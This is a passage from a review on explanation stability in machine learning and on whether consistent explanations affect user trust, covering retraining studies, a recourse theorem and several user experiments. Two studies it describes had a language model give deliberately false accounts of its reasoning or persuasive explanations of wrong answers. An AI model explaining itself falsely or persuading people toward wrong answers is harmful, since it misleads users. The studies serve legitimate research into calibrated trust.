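where $d$ is the distance between the datasets, $L$ describes how sharply the first model responds to its inputs, $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay and $C$ is a small constant. Weight decay pulls both sets of weights towards zero and so towards each other, and quadrupling it halves the first term. The proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which is rarely true of neural networks, so Meyer and colleagues also tested the prediction in practice.

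On the life-expectancy data, raising the weight decay $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average change in gradients after retraining from 0.295 to 0.003. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because weight decay shrinks the gradients and therefore the differences between them. But on a set of loan applications, stronger weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features and their directions, which does not depend on gradient size. Softplus had a weaker effect, reducing the change in gradients from 0.150 to 0.076. Continuing to train the old model also kept explanations more stable than starting from scratch.

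Meyer and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the most stable explanation method. On the loan data, 94% of its top five features stayed the same after retraining, compared with 70% for SHAP, 66% for LIME and 55% for plain gradients. These figures measure only stability, and because SmoothGrad averages over many inputs, it may miss real changes in the model.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, took a related idea from learning theory, where an algorithm is stable if removing one training example makes little difference to the result. They split the training images into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For each image, they compared the explanation from the network that had never seen it with those from the other four. The distance between two explanations was one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. (As a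 result, a complete reversal of the ranking counts as no change.)

They built two measures from these distances. Mean generalizability, or MeGe, uses only pairs of networks that both classified the image correctly. If the average distance between their explanations is $\bar{d}$, then MeGe is $1/(1+\bar{d})$, so an average distance of 0.25 gives 0.8. Relative consistency, or ReCo, also uses pairs in which only one network was correct, and assumes that their explanations should differ more. It looks for the cut-off $\gamma$ that best separates the two groups:

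$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma \bigl[p_{\text{agree}}(\gamma) + p_{\text{differ}}(\gamma) - 1\bigr].$$

Here $p_{\text{agree}}$ is the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that come from pairs in which both networks were correct, and $p_{\text{differ}}$ is the share of larger distances that come from pairs in which only one was correct. A constant explainer gets a perfect MeGe score but does badly on ReCo. But the assumption behind ReCo does not always hold. Two credit models could set different minimum incomes, so that one approves Alice and the other refuses her, both because of her income.

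Fel and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for plain gradients and from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad. MeGe and ReCo both rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, whose ReCo fell from 0.49 to 0.24. These large gains in stability across training sets do not show that the explanations became more faithful. Fel and colleagues found that damaging a network lowered MeGe and ReCo but barely changed a measure of faithfulness, since an explanation can describe a bad model accurately.

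Explanations of a 1-Lipschitz network can still change abruptly. If a model's score is the larger of two numbers, one for debt and one for low savings, the score never changes faster than its inputs, but its gradient jumps from one feature to the other when the two numbers cross.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found a similar problem with adversarial training, which makes a network's predictions robust by training it on images altered to mislead it. The saliency maps became more stable against random noise in the image, but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring the network's internal values during training reduced this side effect, but these networks still did worse on this measure than ordinary ones in all six combinations of dataset and explanation method.

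Faithfulness improved on ordinary networks in five of the six combinations, but accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Fel and colleagues had matched their two kinds of network at about 78% on CIFAR-10, which leaves open whether 1-Lipschitz networks can compete with the best ordinary ones. A lender that smooths its model may get stable, faithful explanations, but it could also make more wrong decisions.

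### When advice has to jump

Even if a model's score changes gradually, useful advice about it may have to change suddenly. Suppose a lender's model accepts loans of up to 24 months, because they are short, and loans of at least 48 months, because the repayments are low. Its score changes gradually in between. Applicants can change the length of their loan by at most 15 months. Someone who asks for 30 months can reach 24 but not 48, so the advice must be to shorten the loan. Someone who asks for 42 months can only reach 48, so the advice must be to lengthen the loan. Between 33 and 39 months, either change would work.

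Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always handle such cases without a jump. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attribution $\varphi(x)$ points towards a satisfactory outcome whenever the person can reach one. In symbols, $\varphi(x) = \alpha(y - x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$ and some satisfactory $y$ within reach. They call a method robust if $\varphi$ is continuous, meaning it never jumps as the input changes. They show that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

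The loan example illustrates the main idea of the proof. The attribution for loan length must be negative at 30 months and positive at 42. If it changes without a jump, it must be zero somewhere between 33 and 39 months. But an attribution of zero doesn't indicate whether to shorten or lengthen the loan, even though everyone in that range could have obtained it by changing its length. Fokkema and colleagues show that the same problem occurs with a function as simple as $x^2$.

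The theorem is about useful advice, which is different from faithfulness. For $x^2$, SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is the exact gradient and is continuous. At $x = 0$ its value is zero, which correctly indicates that a tiny change would have almost no effect but doesn't help someone who could raise the score by making a larger change in either direction.

The conflict arises only for some models. If the set of acceptable applications is convex, meaning that anything between two acceptable applications is also acceptable, the nearest acceptable application moves gradually as the applicant's details change. A counterfactual explanation can then be both useful and robust. The loan example fails this condition because the lender accepts 24 and 48 months but rejects 36.

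When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They also suggest giving people several options instead of one. A lender that recommended only the nearest acceptable loan would tell someone asking for 35 months to shorten the loan and someone asking for 37 to lengthen it. If it offered both options, it could send both applicants the same letter. The letter would need to change only at 33 and 39 months, where one option goes out of reach.

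## Do people trust an AI system more when its explanations are consistent?

Researchers often say that inconsistent explanations damage trust, but few have tested this by giving some people consistent explanations and others inconsistent ones. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models that behave differently, warns that conflicting feature attributions "can undermine trust" and may confuse clinicians who use AI for diagnosis. Bove and colleagues cite several user studies in which disagreement between explanations confused people and lowered their trust.

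The evidence from controlled experiments is limited. Most had only about 30 participants, or changed the system's predictions along with its explanations. The main exception is *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), which reported three experiments with 1,167 participants in total. In these experiments, updating the model changed its explanations but not its predictions.

### New reasons after an update

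Wang and Yin thought that new reasons after an update might clash with what people had learned about the model, which would make them uncomfortable and lower their trust. Or people might expect the update to improve the model and take the new reasons as a sign that it had.

The researchers first used mushrooms because most people know too little about them to judge whether a reason makes sense. Participants from a website for paid online tasks decided whether each of 30 mushrooms was poisonous. For each mushroom, they read a description with five features and made their own prediction. They then saw the model's prediction and the two features that supported it most according to SHAP, and gave a final answer. They could earn a bonus for correct answers, but never found out which answers were correct.

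During the first 15 tasks, participants could learn how the model worked because its explanations repeated three patterns. For example, it predicted "poisonous" because a mushroom had a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. Wang and Yin then announced an update, made everyone wait ten seconds to make the update seem real, and presented 15 more mushrooms.

One group now received explanations identical to those the old model would have given. Feature agreement with the old explanations averaged 0.6 in the second group and 0.1 in the third, so people in the third group usually saw two new reasons. Wang and Yin generated these explanations by retraining the model on different selections of mushrooms. For the second group, most of the training mushrooms had smooth caps, so the cap's surface no longer helped the model tell mushrooms apart and rarely appeared in its explanations.

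Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale before and after the update. Wang and Yin measured reliance as the share of final answers that matched the model's prediction.

In total, 361 participants passed the attention checks. Those whose explanations had changed were somewhat more likely to say that the updated model used very different features. The 0.6 group differed from the unchanged group by 0.23 standard deviations and the 0.1 group by 0.20, though the 95% confidence interval for the latter just included zero. How similar the explanations were had no reliable effect on trust or reliance. The small differences in perceived change suggest that many participants hardly noticed it, though people may also not mind when a model's reasons change.

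Wang and Yin therefore looked more closely at the 98 participants who had correctly answered all three questions about how the original model worked. In this group, people who perceived a larger change in the explanations were more likely to believe that the model had become more accurate, and those who believed this reported larger gains in trust. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stable explanations earned trust. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume updates are improvements and guess how large the improvement is from how much the explanations changed.

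Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found a similar assumption in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Their participants corrected a simulated agent as it moved around a grid collecting coloured balls, then compared its old and new behaviour. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the instructions warned that an update could make the agent worse. They may have been more optimistic than other users because the updates were based on their own corrections.

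The link between perceived change and perceived accuracy is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. Wang and Yin randomly assigned the explanations but not these perceptions, which they measured with ratings on the same questionnaire. Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both. If changed explanations raised trust by increasing perceived accuracy, trust should also have risen overall in the groups that saw them, unless something else lowered it. Wang and Yin suspect such an opposing effect but have not identified one.

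### Reasons that match what people already believe

The other two experiments were about loans, a subject most people have opinions about. In a pilot study, 184 people judged how relevant 13 facts were to whether a borrower would default. They considered the loan amount, annual income and credit score the most relevant. The least relevant were the month of the loan, the borrower's state, and the month the borrower opened their first credit account.

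Wang and Yin used these opinions to control how sensible the explanations seemed. In one experiment, the original model gave implausible reasons, such as predicting that an applicant would repay and citing the fact that they lived in California and had opened their first account in August. Updates that changed the explanations more also made them more plausible. In the other experiment, the original model gave plausible reasons, such as a good credit score and an income of $40,000 to $60,000, and the update replaced them with implausible ones. As before, the updated models all made the same predictions.

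The table compares people who saw almost entirely new reasons with those whose explanations stayed the same. The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The "best-informed" participants are those who correctly answered all three questions about the original model. There were 112 of them in one experiment and 120 in the other.

| Outcome | Reasons became more plausible | Reasons became less plausible |
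|---|---|---|
| Valid participants | 394 | 412 |
| Feature agreement with the old explanations | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Change in trust, everyone | 0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) |
| Change in trust, best-informed | 0.523 (0.066 to 0.965) | −0.521 (−0.901 to −0.103) |
| Change in satisfaction, everyone | 0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |
| Change in satisfaction, best-informed | 0.685 (0.215 to 1.140) | −0.608 (−0.978 to −0.200) |
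| Change in reliance | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Trust rose when the new reasons were more plausible and fell when they were less so. Across all participants, the intervals for the effect on trust barely include zero, so the evidence is stronger for satisfaction and for the best-informed participants.

These results separate two ways an explanation can be consistent. It can be consistent over time, agreeing with the reasons the system gave before, or consistent with prior belief, agreeing with what the person already thinks. If Alice's lender had always cited the month of her loan, its letters would be consistent over time but would clash with her beliefs. If it then began to cite her income, its letters would match her beliefs better but would no longer be consistent over time.

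A general preference for consistency over time should have lowered trust in both loan experiments, because the explanations changed by about the same amount in each. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let $c$ be the effect of the change itself, and let $p$ be the effect of more plausible reasons, with $-p$ for less plausible ones. For the best-informed participants,

$$c + p = 0.523, \qquad c - p = -0.521,$$

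so $c = 0.001$ and $p = 0.522$. Almost all of the effect comes from plausibility. The same calculation for all participants gives a $c$ of about 0.03. The margin of error is about 0.3 for the best-informed and 0.17 for everyone, so change could still have a modest effect in either direction. The calculation also assumes that gaining plausible reasons helps as much as losing them hurts.

That assumption may be wrong. When the explanations became less plausible, people who noticed this also thought the model had become less accurate. When the explanations became more plausible, there was almost no correlation (0.135) between noticing this and thinking the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people take sensible reasons for granted and react mainly when they disappear.

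Before the experiments, Wang and Yin also considered that people might welcome strange new reasons from a model they trusted, assuming it had found patterns that humans had missed. Their participants did not react this way, perhaps because nobody told them why the reasons had changed.

Research with other methods also suggests that prior beliefs matter. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians who treat people with HIV said they would decide whether to trust the system by continually comparing it with their own clinical judgement. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found that adding an explanation to a 97% accurate classifier lowered people's trust in it, even when the explanation was faithful. They suggest that people expected human-like reasoning and were disappointed to see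 statistical associations. If so, a perfectly stable explanation could keep trust low by showing the same unexpected reasons every time.

This makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which people trust stable explanations more. If the stable explanations cite sensible reasons and the unstable ones include strange ones, people may simply prefer the sensible reasons. A fair test has to make both sets equally plausible. Wang and Yin roughly did this by using mushrooms, a subject most people knew little about.

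### Why reliance may not have changed

Wang and Yin found no reliable change in reliance in any of their experiments, even when people reported more or less trust. Part of the reason may be their measure, which counted every final answer that matched the model's prediction, including answers people would have given anyway. If a participant already agreed with the model on 11 of 15 loans, the explanation could persuade them to switch on only four. One extra switch would raise the score by about 7 percentage points, even though the participant would have adopted the model's answer in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed.

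Wang and Yin also calculated how often people switched when they had disagreed with the model. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in the original one at 0.63 to 0.69. The two measures are clearly related, but more than half of the variation in one is unexplained by the other.

Participants may also have paid little attention to the explanations when they made decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of AI decision support, found that people often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Wang and Yin's participants may have noticed enough to form the overall opinion of the model that they gave in the questionnaire, but decided individual cases mainly from the facts and the prediction.

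In the loan experiments, the best-informed participants tended to rely on the model more if they thought its explanations had come closer to their own knowledge. This is again a correlation between people's impressions and their behaviour, and it was too weak to produce a reliable difference between the groups.

Wang and Yin regard their results as likely upper limits on the effect of changed explanations, because they made the changes unusually obvious. This seems reasonable for model updates, but it may not apply to reruns. Their participants knew that the model had changed, so they could attribute the new explanations to the update, and they never saw two explanations of the same mushroom or loan. If Alice received two different lists of reasons for one refusal and the lender had not updated its model, she could not attribute the difference to an update. Her trust might fall much further,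 but these experiments do not test this.

### Small corrections to a student's record

People may also see an explanation change after someone corrects a minor detail. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, tested this with 30 participants recruited from the researchers' own social networks. Each participant predicted secondary-school students' grades, from A+ to F, using ten facts such as absences, study time and past failures. In the stability tasks, the researchers made two small changes to a student's record, one after the other, and showed an updated LIME explanation after each. The feature weights barely changed in the stable version but fluctuated considerably in the unstable one.

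Participants then rated their trust by answering five questions, including whether they found the system trustworthy and its results reliable. Their ratings did not differ significantly between stable and unstable explanations. The researchers also calculated what they call "behaviour-based trust", which was higher with stable explanations ($t = 3.842$, $p < 0.001$).

But "behaviour-based trust" is the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate, which is closer to a test score than to trust. If past failures have the largest weight in every explanation, a participant can easily use this to predict the next student's performance. If the largest weight shifts between failures, absences and study time, prediction is harder and the participant will probably make more mistakes. The score would then fall even if the participant trusted the system just as much. Someone who rightly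 ignored a bad explanation would raise their score by distrusting it.

Another problem is that the researchers altered the explanations by hand instead of using LIME's actual output before and after each correction. They made the stable explanations by slightly varying ones they had already adjusted to match the features' true importance. Explanations that vary considerably cannot all match the same true values, so the unstable ones were probably less faithful as well as less stable. The difference in scores could therefore be due to either property.

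In a separate set of tasks, Wang and colleagues varied faithfulness by comparing high-fidelity explanations, low-fidelity explanations and no explanation, using both LIME and SHAP. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between these conditions. The share of appropriate decisions was higher with either kind of explanation than with none, but high-fidelity explanations did no better than low-fidelity ones. The choice between LIME and SHAP also made no significant difference.

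The lack of a difference between high and low fidelity is surprising if the score reflects how useful the explanations were. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers also asked participants to consider the true importance of the features, which could have helped them compensate for a misleading explanation.

Even the high-fidelity explanations were faithful only in a limited sense. Wang and colleagues took the true values from permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values lowers a model's performance across many cases. This measure describes the model as a whole, so an explanation could match it and still be wrong about an individual student.

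### When two advisers disagree

In Wang and Yin's experiments, people met the conflicting explanations at different times. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports interviews in which people saw them side by side. The participants were 15 researchers in education, all of whom also taught. (Another five people took part in pilot interviews.)

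The educators first rated how much they needed various qualities in an explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistency scored 3.66 for a tutor with one student, 4.53 for a teacher with a class of 30, and 4.8 for a principal who makes decisions for a whole school. Across the three settings, however, it scored only 0.105 points higher than the other qualities on average.

Swamy then asked them to imagine teaching a large course with help from either two human teaching assistants or two AI models. Both kinds of adviser had seen the same information about the students. The models shared the same design, and each was 96.65% accurate. The educators considered three students:

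- For one student, both advisers agreed that the student was struggling and gave slightly different reasons.
- For another, they gave completely different reasons, and one adviser's reasons were easier to act on.
- For the last, they disagreed about the prediction as well as the reasons.

The educators trusted fewer of the models as the disagreement grew, and the number fell considerably even when only the reasons differed greatly. The number of teaching assistants they trusted stayed about the same. One participant explained that people "tolerate more error margin to humans than models". All 15 believed that two assistants could reach the same conclusion for slightly different reasons, but three could not imagine this of two models with the same design.

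Retraining a model with another random seed can change which inputs it relies on. Swamy trained five similarly accurate models this way for the same thesis. The time students spent on videos in week 10 had an importance score of 0.00 in one model and 0.34 in another.

The comparison with humans is not entirely even. Swamy gave an accuracy figure for the models but not for the assistants, so people may have expected more agreement from the models. Some participants also ignored the instruction that both kinds of adviser had the same information, and 40% said the models lacked a complete picture of the student. They may have assumed that two assistants could notice different sides of a student, while two models given identical data should agree.

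The cases were also imaginary, so the educators' choices affected no real students. Their stated trust did not always match what they said they would do. Some chose to act on a reason from a model they had not named as trustworthy.

In a larger experiment, described in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw a model's prediction and the words in the review that supported it. Another group also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. The people who saw both models reported less trust in the AI's predictions and followed the first model less often on the eight reviews it got wrong. Their overall accuracy did not fall significantly.

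This shows that disagreement can reduce both trust and reliance, but the predictions conflicted as well as the explanations. People might have become cautious simply because they learned that another model predicted the opposite. To separate the two effects, Reingold and colleagues would have needed a group that saw the second prediction without its explanation.

One group in the study saw words for and against the prediction, both taken from the main model's own explanation. This group followed the model's wrong predictions more often than people who saw a second model disagree. People may treat evidence on both sides as a normal part of a decision. For example, a letter refusing Alice a loan could still mention her good credit history.

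Research on professionals who use such systems at work is only beginning. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) examined how Australian critical-care clinicians respond when different methods explain the same prediction differently, and reports that no one had yet studied this from a clinical or human-centred perspective. Because the study is qualitative, it can suggest why clinicians might lose trust but cannot measure how much a given disagreement would lower it.

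### Chatbots that keep changing their style

A chatbot can be inconsistent in another way, by answering one question briefly and the next at great length. Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, studied this with 31 graduate students who answered verbal reasoning questions. The students believed a chatbot was helping them, but the researchers were sending prewritten answers. Some were short lists with symbols marking the right and wrong options. Others were several paragraphs long, poorly organised or vague.

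Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.617) and felt that their learning had suffered more. But the number of questions they answered correctly was almost unrelated to how much inconsistency they noticed (a correlation of 0.068) or how much damage to trust they reported (0.125).

The correlation with trust is less informative than its size suggests. Every student saw the same four styles, so the study could compare students only by how much inconsistency they noticed, not by whether the answers they received were consistent. The survey's wording may also have created part of the correlation. One item asked whether students had noticed inconsistencies, and another asked whether those inconsistencies had affected their trust. A student who had noticed none would answer "none at all" to the second, which would produce a correlation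 even if inconsistency did little harm to trust.

The students may also have disliked some of the styles more than the variation between them. When they chose which features of the answers had affected their understanding, 86% selected poor organisation, 72% vagueness and 48% inconsistency. They would probably not have liked a consistently vague chatbot any better.

Srinivasaprasad and colleagues varied only the style and clarity of the answers, not their factual correctness. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants often noticed contradictions within a single answer and treated them as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

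## Does trust built on consistent explanations track whether the system is right?

A loan officer may trust a credit model because its explanations never seem to change. That trust helps only if it is related to whether the model is right. To test for that relationship, researchers need a definition of well-founded trust and experiments in which the model is sometimes wrong.

### Trust that would fall if the system got worse

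*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract. A loan officer might trust a model to predict defaults correctly, or to ignore an applicant's gender. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's ability to keep the contract causes that trust.

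Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A developer with a large budget will often produce both a good model and a good interface, so people who trust polished programs will often be right. But if the model got worse, the interface would look the same and they would trust the program just as much, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model works well.

Stable explanations could lead people to keep trusting a model that has become less accurate. A careful lender might have both an accurate model and stable explanations. If the model's accuracy then fell from 90% to 60% while its explanations stayed as stable as before, a loan officer who relied on that stability wouldn't notice the drop. The officer's trust would be warranted only if a worse model also gave less stable explanations and the officer reacted to the difference.

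Jacovi, Miller and colleagues derive a test from their definition. Researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The test measures resolution, a concept from Lee and See's older work on automation. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that Lee and See distinguished resolution, which is how much trust changes when a system's capabilities change, from calibration.

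It also needs participants who have something to lose and who depend on the system, and many experiments lack them. Someone who already knows the answer takes no risk by accepting the AI's advice, so asking whether they trust the AI reveals little.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* uses "warranted trust" more loosely, to mean switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. People can meet this definition by luck, because someone who switches after reading a fluent explanation might have switched to a wrong answer too. Among participants who saw text explanations, those without AI experience switched to the AI's wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it differed from their first choice, compared with 36.9% for those with AI experience.

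### Faults that people could see, and one they could not

Papenmeier and colleagues came close to running the full test in 2019, but they compared different groups instead of measuring the same people twice. Their 286 valid participants, acting as social media administrators, labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with help from a classifier. The groups differed in the classifier's accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) and in whether it highlighted the words that had driven its decision, random words or nothing. The table gives the average trust score in each group.

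| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Words that drove the decision | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Participants trusted the worst classifier least, whatever they were shown, so much of their trust was warranted. However, most people can recognise offensive language, and these participants had just labelled the same tweets themselves, so they could see the classifiers' mistakes without any explanation.

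Participants also rated the worst classifier as less predictable than the best one, though it was equally predictable. It had been trained on reversed labels and always gave the opposite answer, so anyone could have used it by reversing its output. People's sense of predictability therefore seems to depend partly on whether the system is right, which complicates the argument that predictability produces trust.

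Participants' behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people replaced a correct label with the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% accurate classifier, they did so at 36% of opportunities when it highlighted the words it had used, 17% when it highlighted random words and 6% when it highlighted nothing. Faithful explanations may therefore have made an accurate model's rare mistakes more convincing. The evidence is thin, because this classifier made only about one mistake per participant, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

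People have more difficulty when the fault is in how the model decides. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to consider whether defendants had been in jail before or had missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored previous jail time and missed court dates.

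They also produced three sets of if-then rules to explain the model. Each set matched the model's predictions for 97% to 99% of defendants in a test set. Rules can match the model without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

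| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, past jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with past jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large. Students who saw the misleading rules wrongly trusted the model to ignore race. Removing race from the model would not have changed the rules they saw, so it would not have changed their answers.

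The rules were also the same for every defendant, so a student looking for inconsistency would have found none. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the rules high-fidelity because they reproduced the model's predictions, but they did not reflect how the model made those predictions. When six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, only one student trusted it. This group was tiny, but the result suggests that seeing several explanations can reveal what a single one leaves out.

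### When an answer contradicts itself

An explanation that contradicts itself might warn people about an error. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 308 participants, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had chosen the right one. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this.

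Half of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of supporting facts. Kim and colleagues call this an explanation, but it gives reasons to believe the answer and may not describe how a model reached it. Three of the 12 paragraphs prepared for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

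When Theta was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if its explanation was consistent, 69.7% if the explanation contradicted itself, and about 73% if there was no explanation. Consistent explanations therefore made errors more convincing, and contradictions removed this effect.

An explanation that contradicted a wrong answer was a weak warning, since about seven in ten people still accepted the answer. They also rated these explanations 5.13 on a seven-point scale as justifications, compared with 5.59 for consistent ones. Wrong answers without an explanation averaged about 3.4.

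The experiment has several limits as evidence about consistency:

- The contradictions were inside single answers. People did not see two explanations of the same case, or an explanation that changed over time.
- The researchers did not add or remove the contradictions. These occurred naturally in three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.
- No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation. Contradictions might have made people reject right answers just as often, in which case their trust would have fallen without becoming any better at tracking the truth.

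The contradictions also revealed the right answer. A reader who compared 213 million with 430 million could tell that Brazil has about half the continent's population. In another case, Theta answered that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Some people may have rejected these answers because they found the correct one in the explanation, without thinking that inconsistency made Theta unreliable. Two conflicting lists of reasons for Alice's refusal would not show her the right answer.

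### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People often see an explanation with no others to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI assistants to write headlines. Some assistants explained their suggestions, and the researchers had told the language model to give a deliberately false account of its reasoning in some of these explanations. When people rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between response types ($p = 0.60$) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those with false explanations lower.

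This suggests that comparison helps people notice a poor explanation. But they may have disliked how the false explanations read without realising that they were false. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the other explanations described the model's reasoning accurately, which they acknowledge is doubtful. Which headline is better is a matter of taste, so the study cannot show whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, and found that they did not always trust the better one more.

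In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates, 25 per group, eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems had definite answers, but participants could rarely check them. A language model had solved four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

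One group saw only the answers. Another also saw an argument for each answer, and a third saw arguments for and against it. The remaining groups saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, or a summary of that text.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|
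| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

One-sided arguments raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. In Palod and colleagues' own table, however, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. This does not support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them and increase false trust. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations helped them somewhat.

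False trust fell because one-sided arguments raised the acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. People accepted more wrong answers in total, but these made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The extra errors matter more when each mistake does a lot of harm, such as when one wrongly approved loan loses a lender as much as many good loans earn. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 3.8-point increase amounts to about four answers and could easily be due to chance.

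When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were correct, compared with about 44% of the others. Acceptance differed by 51 points and correctness by only 11, so people reacted to the traces much more strongly than the evidence justified. It is uncertain which came first, since people who had already accepted an answer might then have called its trace helpful.

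Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers, 10 of them right and 30 wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, some with statistics and citations and others with a sympathetic tone. The researchers then removed the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

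Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. According to the paper's summary, trust was almost equal, averaging 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, but these averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. When people said they had used their own knowledge, right answers averaged 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Leaving out these ratings probably hides some of the difference, because people who recognise an error are likely to say they used their own knowledge.

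The overall difference in trust is still small, and it depended heavily on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. Trust was lower for wrong answers than right ones in mathematics (3.95 compared with 4.98) but higher in biology and medicine (5.10 compared with 4.76). Trust therefore tended to track correctness where people could judge the answer themselves, but not on hard questions, where they most needed help.

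Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this failure. People might have trusted wrong answers to hard questions just as much without explanations. Although three quarters of the answers were wrong, Fan and colleagues estimate that trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the session.

Accepting more of an AI's advice can still improve people's decisions if the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw written explanations and separate advice for each type of data. These additions raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, though this drop could be due to chance.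 Overall, the share of advice that people responded to correctly rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

This improvement depended on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 56.4% and 55.8%. If it had been right a quarter of the time, people would have done worse with the fuller version, at 45.9% compared with 49.8%. In an experiment with a mostly accurate AI, greater trust can therefore look like better judgement.

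### Removing the warning but not the error

How much people lose when explanations become more consistent depends on whether inconsistency was more common when the system was wrong.

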